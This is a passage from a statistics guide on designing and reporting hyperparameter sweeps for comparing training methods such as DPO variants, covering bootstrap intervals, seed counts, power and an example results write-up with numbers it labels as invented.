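A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculating the summary each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated values serves as the interval. Agarwal and colleagues resample runs separately within each task. A sweep has three levels, each of which needs its own treatment:

- *Settings.* For a claim about a fixed grid, keep every setting in each resample. For a claim about a wider space from which the settings came at random, draw whole settings, each with all its runs.
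- *Seeds.* For a fixed grid, draw five runs with replacement for each method at each setting. If the methods share seeds, draw the pairs.
- *Prompts.* Draw one new set of prompts per resample and use it for every model. If the benchmark contains related prompts, such as translations of one question, draw whole groups.

Researchers who resample settings shouldn't also resample the seeds within them. The differences between settings already include seed variation, so resampling both counts that variation twice and makes the interval somewhat too wide.

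Resampling too few seeds makes intervals too narrow. With five runs, it understates the variance of their average by a fifth, so the standard error is about 11% too small. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for one game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to reach roughly their stated coverage, while intervals for a summary over 26 games needed only five to ten. A sweep with five seeds may therefore give a usable interval for the average over the grid but not for each setting.

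This bootstrap centres the interval for the share of winning settings too close to 50%, because resampling the seeds adds a second layer of noise. For example, if A's true gain is half a standard deviation at every setting, the expected share with five seeds is 79%, but resampling lowers it to about 72%.

A better estimate of the true share starts from the average difference $\bar D$ and the variance of the observed differences $s_D^2$. With $s$ seeds per method, seed variation contributes $2\sigma^2/s$ to that variance. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of how much the true differences vary between settings:

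$$\hat\omega^2=s_D^2-\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{s},\qquad \text{estimated true share}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar D}{\hat\omega}\right)$$

This assumes that the true differences follow a normal distribution. With a dozen settings the estimate is rough, and $\hat\omega^2$ can be negative, in which case seed variation alone could explain the observed spread.

### Mapping the difference between two methods

In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) estimate the difference at settings they did not try. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at any point in the search space and how uncertain that prediction is. They then test the settings whose results would most reduce the total uncertainty. A conventional search would test settings that look likely to score well, which leaves the rest of the space poorly understood.

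They applied this to the dispute about Adam and SGD that Cooper and colleagues also studied. They ran three batches of 32 settings, varying the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's ε from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. SGD with momentum was better at learning rates from 0.001 to about 0.3, which is about 62% of the range on a logarithmic scale, and Adam was better at lower and higher rates. (The paper prints the upper boundary as $10^{1/2}$, about 3.2, which lies outside the search space, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

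The map is more useful than that percentage because it shows where each optimiser performs better. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser may matter little once the learning rate is suitable. They also found that ε had almost no effect, whereas Cooper and colleagues found that SGD's advantage disappeared when they searched a wider range of ε. Bell and colleagues tested ε only up to 0.0001, which may have been too low for Adam to start behaving like SGD with momentum.

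They trained each optimiser once per setting, and suggest that modelling the noise could help researchers decide whether to repeat a setting or try a new one. Researchers face the same choice when running a grid with a fixed number of runs.

### A design with 120 runs

Suppose that researchers can afford 120 runs, 60 for each method, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. They could train both methods at 12 settings with five seeds each. The standard error of the difference at one setting is then

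$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 1.26,$$

and the standard error of the average over the grid is $1.26/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.37$. A test at the 5% level would detect a true average gain of 1 point with about 78% power. At a single setting, the power to detect the same gain is only about 12%, and a correction for testing twelve settings lowers it to 2%. This design can show that A is better on average over the grid, but it can't identify the settings responsible unless their gains are several points.

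The alternative is to train both methods at 60 settings with one seed per setting. The table compares the two designs. The rows for a wider space are calculated assuming that the settings were drawn at random from that space and that A's true gain varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| | 12 settings, 5 seeds | 60 settings, 1 seed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at one setting | 1.26 | 2.83 |
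| Standard error of the average over the tested settings | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Standard error of the average over a wider space | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Power for a 1-point average gain, tested settings | 78% | 78% |
| Power for a 1-point average gain, wider space | 27% | 59% |
| Expected share of wins if A gains 1 point everywhere | 79% | 64% |

Twelve settings with five seeds each and sixty settings with one seed each measure the average over the tested settings equally well. The twelve-setting design is better for describing a small grid that users will choose from, and its repeated runs provide the estimate of seed variation that the formula for the true share requires. The sixty-setting design is better for a claim about a wide space, but without repeated runs nobody can tell whether a loss at one setting is real.

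With either design, a claim about tuned methods would also need new runs at each method's chosen setting.

The 78% power also leaves out uncertainty from the test prompts, which all 120 models share. If the prompts add a standard error of 0.3 points to the average difference, the total standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.47 and the power falls to 56%. Adding runs would not reduce the part that comes from the prompts.

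### The smallest useful gain and the largest acceptable loss

A statistically significant gain may still be too small to justify switching methods. Researchers should therefore state the smallest gain worth having before they see the results, and claim a useful improvement only if the whole confidence interval lies above it. That threshold depends on the new method's drawbacks, such as longer training or an extra hyperparameter.

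This standard is much harder to meet. If the smallest useful gain is 0.5 points and the true average gain is 1 point, the 12-setting design has only 28% power, before allowing for prompts. For 80% power, the true average gain would have to be about 1.5 points.

A user may also want to know that the new method won't do serious harm at any setting in the grid. If a loss of more than 2 points is unacceptable, this claim requires the lower limit of A's difference to be above −2 at every setting. One-sided 95% limits are enough, without a correction for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any one setting fails.

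Even if A is truly 1 point better at every setting, A would pass at a given setting only 77% of the time and at all twelve only 4%. Raising the chance of passing at all twelve to 80% would take 13 seeds per method at each setting, or 312 runs. Authors who can't do that many runs can instead test the limit at just the setting they recommend, and list the settings where a loss larger than the limit remains possible.

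### Claims across models, datasets and judges

For a claim of general improvement, the number of model-dataset combinations matters more than the number of runs in each. With five combinations, a sign test can't give a two-sided p-value below 6.25%, even if the new method wins every time. Bouthillier and colleagues note that tests across datasets have very little power with the three to five datasets typical of machine-learning papers.

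When there are few datasets, they describe the alternative of accepting a method only if it improves on every one. This is demanding, because if A has a true average gain of 1 point on four combinations, and each comparison has 78% power, all four will be significant only 37% of the time. Authors should publish each result with its interval so that readers can distinguish a real failure to transfer from a lack of power.

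Each model and dataset needs its own search range, because Mahadik and Golebiowski found that DPO's best setting on one dataset could be its worst on another.

Scoring the existing answers with a second judge takes much less compute than retraining the models, but it doesn't count as another replication because the trained models are the same.

### A model report

The following results are invented. Method A is a variant of DPO in which β has the same role, so the settings can be matched. The table gives A's win rate minus DPO's in percentage points, averaged over five seeds:

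| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| 6e-7 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| 1.2e-6 | +2.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2.4e-6 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +2.6 |

The summary table covers the average, its dependence on the grid and the result after tuning:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference over the grid | +1.5 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| Average without the highest learning rate | +0.8 | −0.2 to +1.8 |
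| Probability that one run of A beats one run of DPO at the same setting | 68% | 57% to 78% |
| Difference after tuning both methods | +0.4 | −2.4 to +3.2 |

The results paragraph could read:

> A and DPO each ran at 12 matched settings, weighted equally, with five seeds per setting. No run diverged. The grid included learning rates both low enough and high enough to reduce DPO's score. A's win rate was on average 1.5 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.4, from resampling seeds and prompts), above the 0.5 points fixed in advance as the smallest useful gain. A permutation test of the average difference gave p < 0.001. A scored higher at 10 settings and lower at two. More than half of the total gain came from the highest learning rate, and without it the interval includes zero. At three settings, the results do not rule out a loss of more than 2 points for A. Each method was also tuned over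 12 settings, scored on separate prompts, and then run five more times at the setting with the best average. The difference between the tuned methods was 0.4 points (−2.4 to 3.2), which does not establish an advantage after tuning. All results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, one preference dataset and one judge.

These results support the claim that A is better than DPO on average over this grid, mainly because A tolerates a high learning rate. They don't support an unqualified claim that A robustly outperforms DPO. The 83% share would be the same if A's largest gains were at the lowest learning rate, but the advice for users would be different.

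### A version for few runs

Authors limited to 16 runs could train both methods at four learning rates, with one value of β and two seeds each. With the same seed variation, the average difference has a standard error of 1 point. Because so few runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, the true gain would have to be about 3 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Authors can still detect a large problem with 16 runs, such as a collapse at a common learning rate.

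The report can be correspondingly short. Again with invented numbers:

> A and DPO were each run at four learning rates, with β = 0.1 and two seeds per setting. A's average score minus DPO's was +0.5, −1.0, +1.8 and +3.5 points, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. The average difference across the four rates was +1.2 points (95% interval −1.1 to 3.5, covering seed variation only). These runs do not establish which method is better, and no other models, datasets or values of β were tested.

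If even 16 runs are too many, authors can train each method with five seeds at DPO's published default setting. These ten runs would support a claim about that setting if the gain is large. Spreading them over five settings would show more of how the gain varies between settings, but could not separate that variation from variation between seeds. In both cases, authors should publish every score and the models' answers so that others can add runs or apply a different judge without repeating the training.
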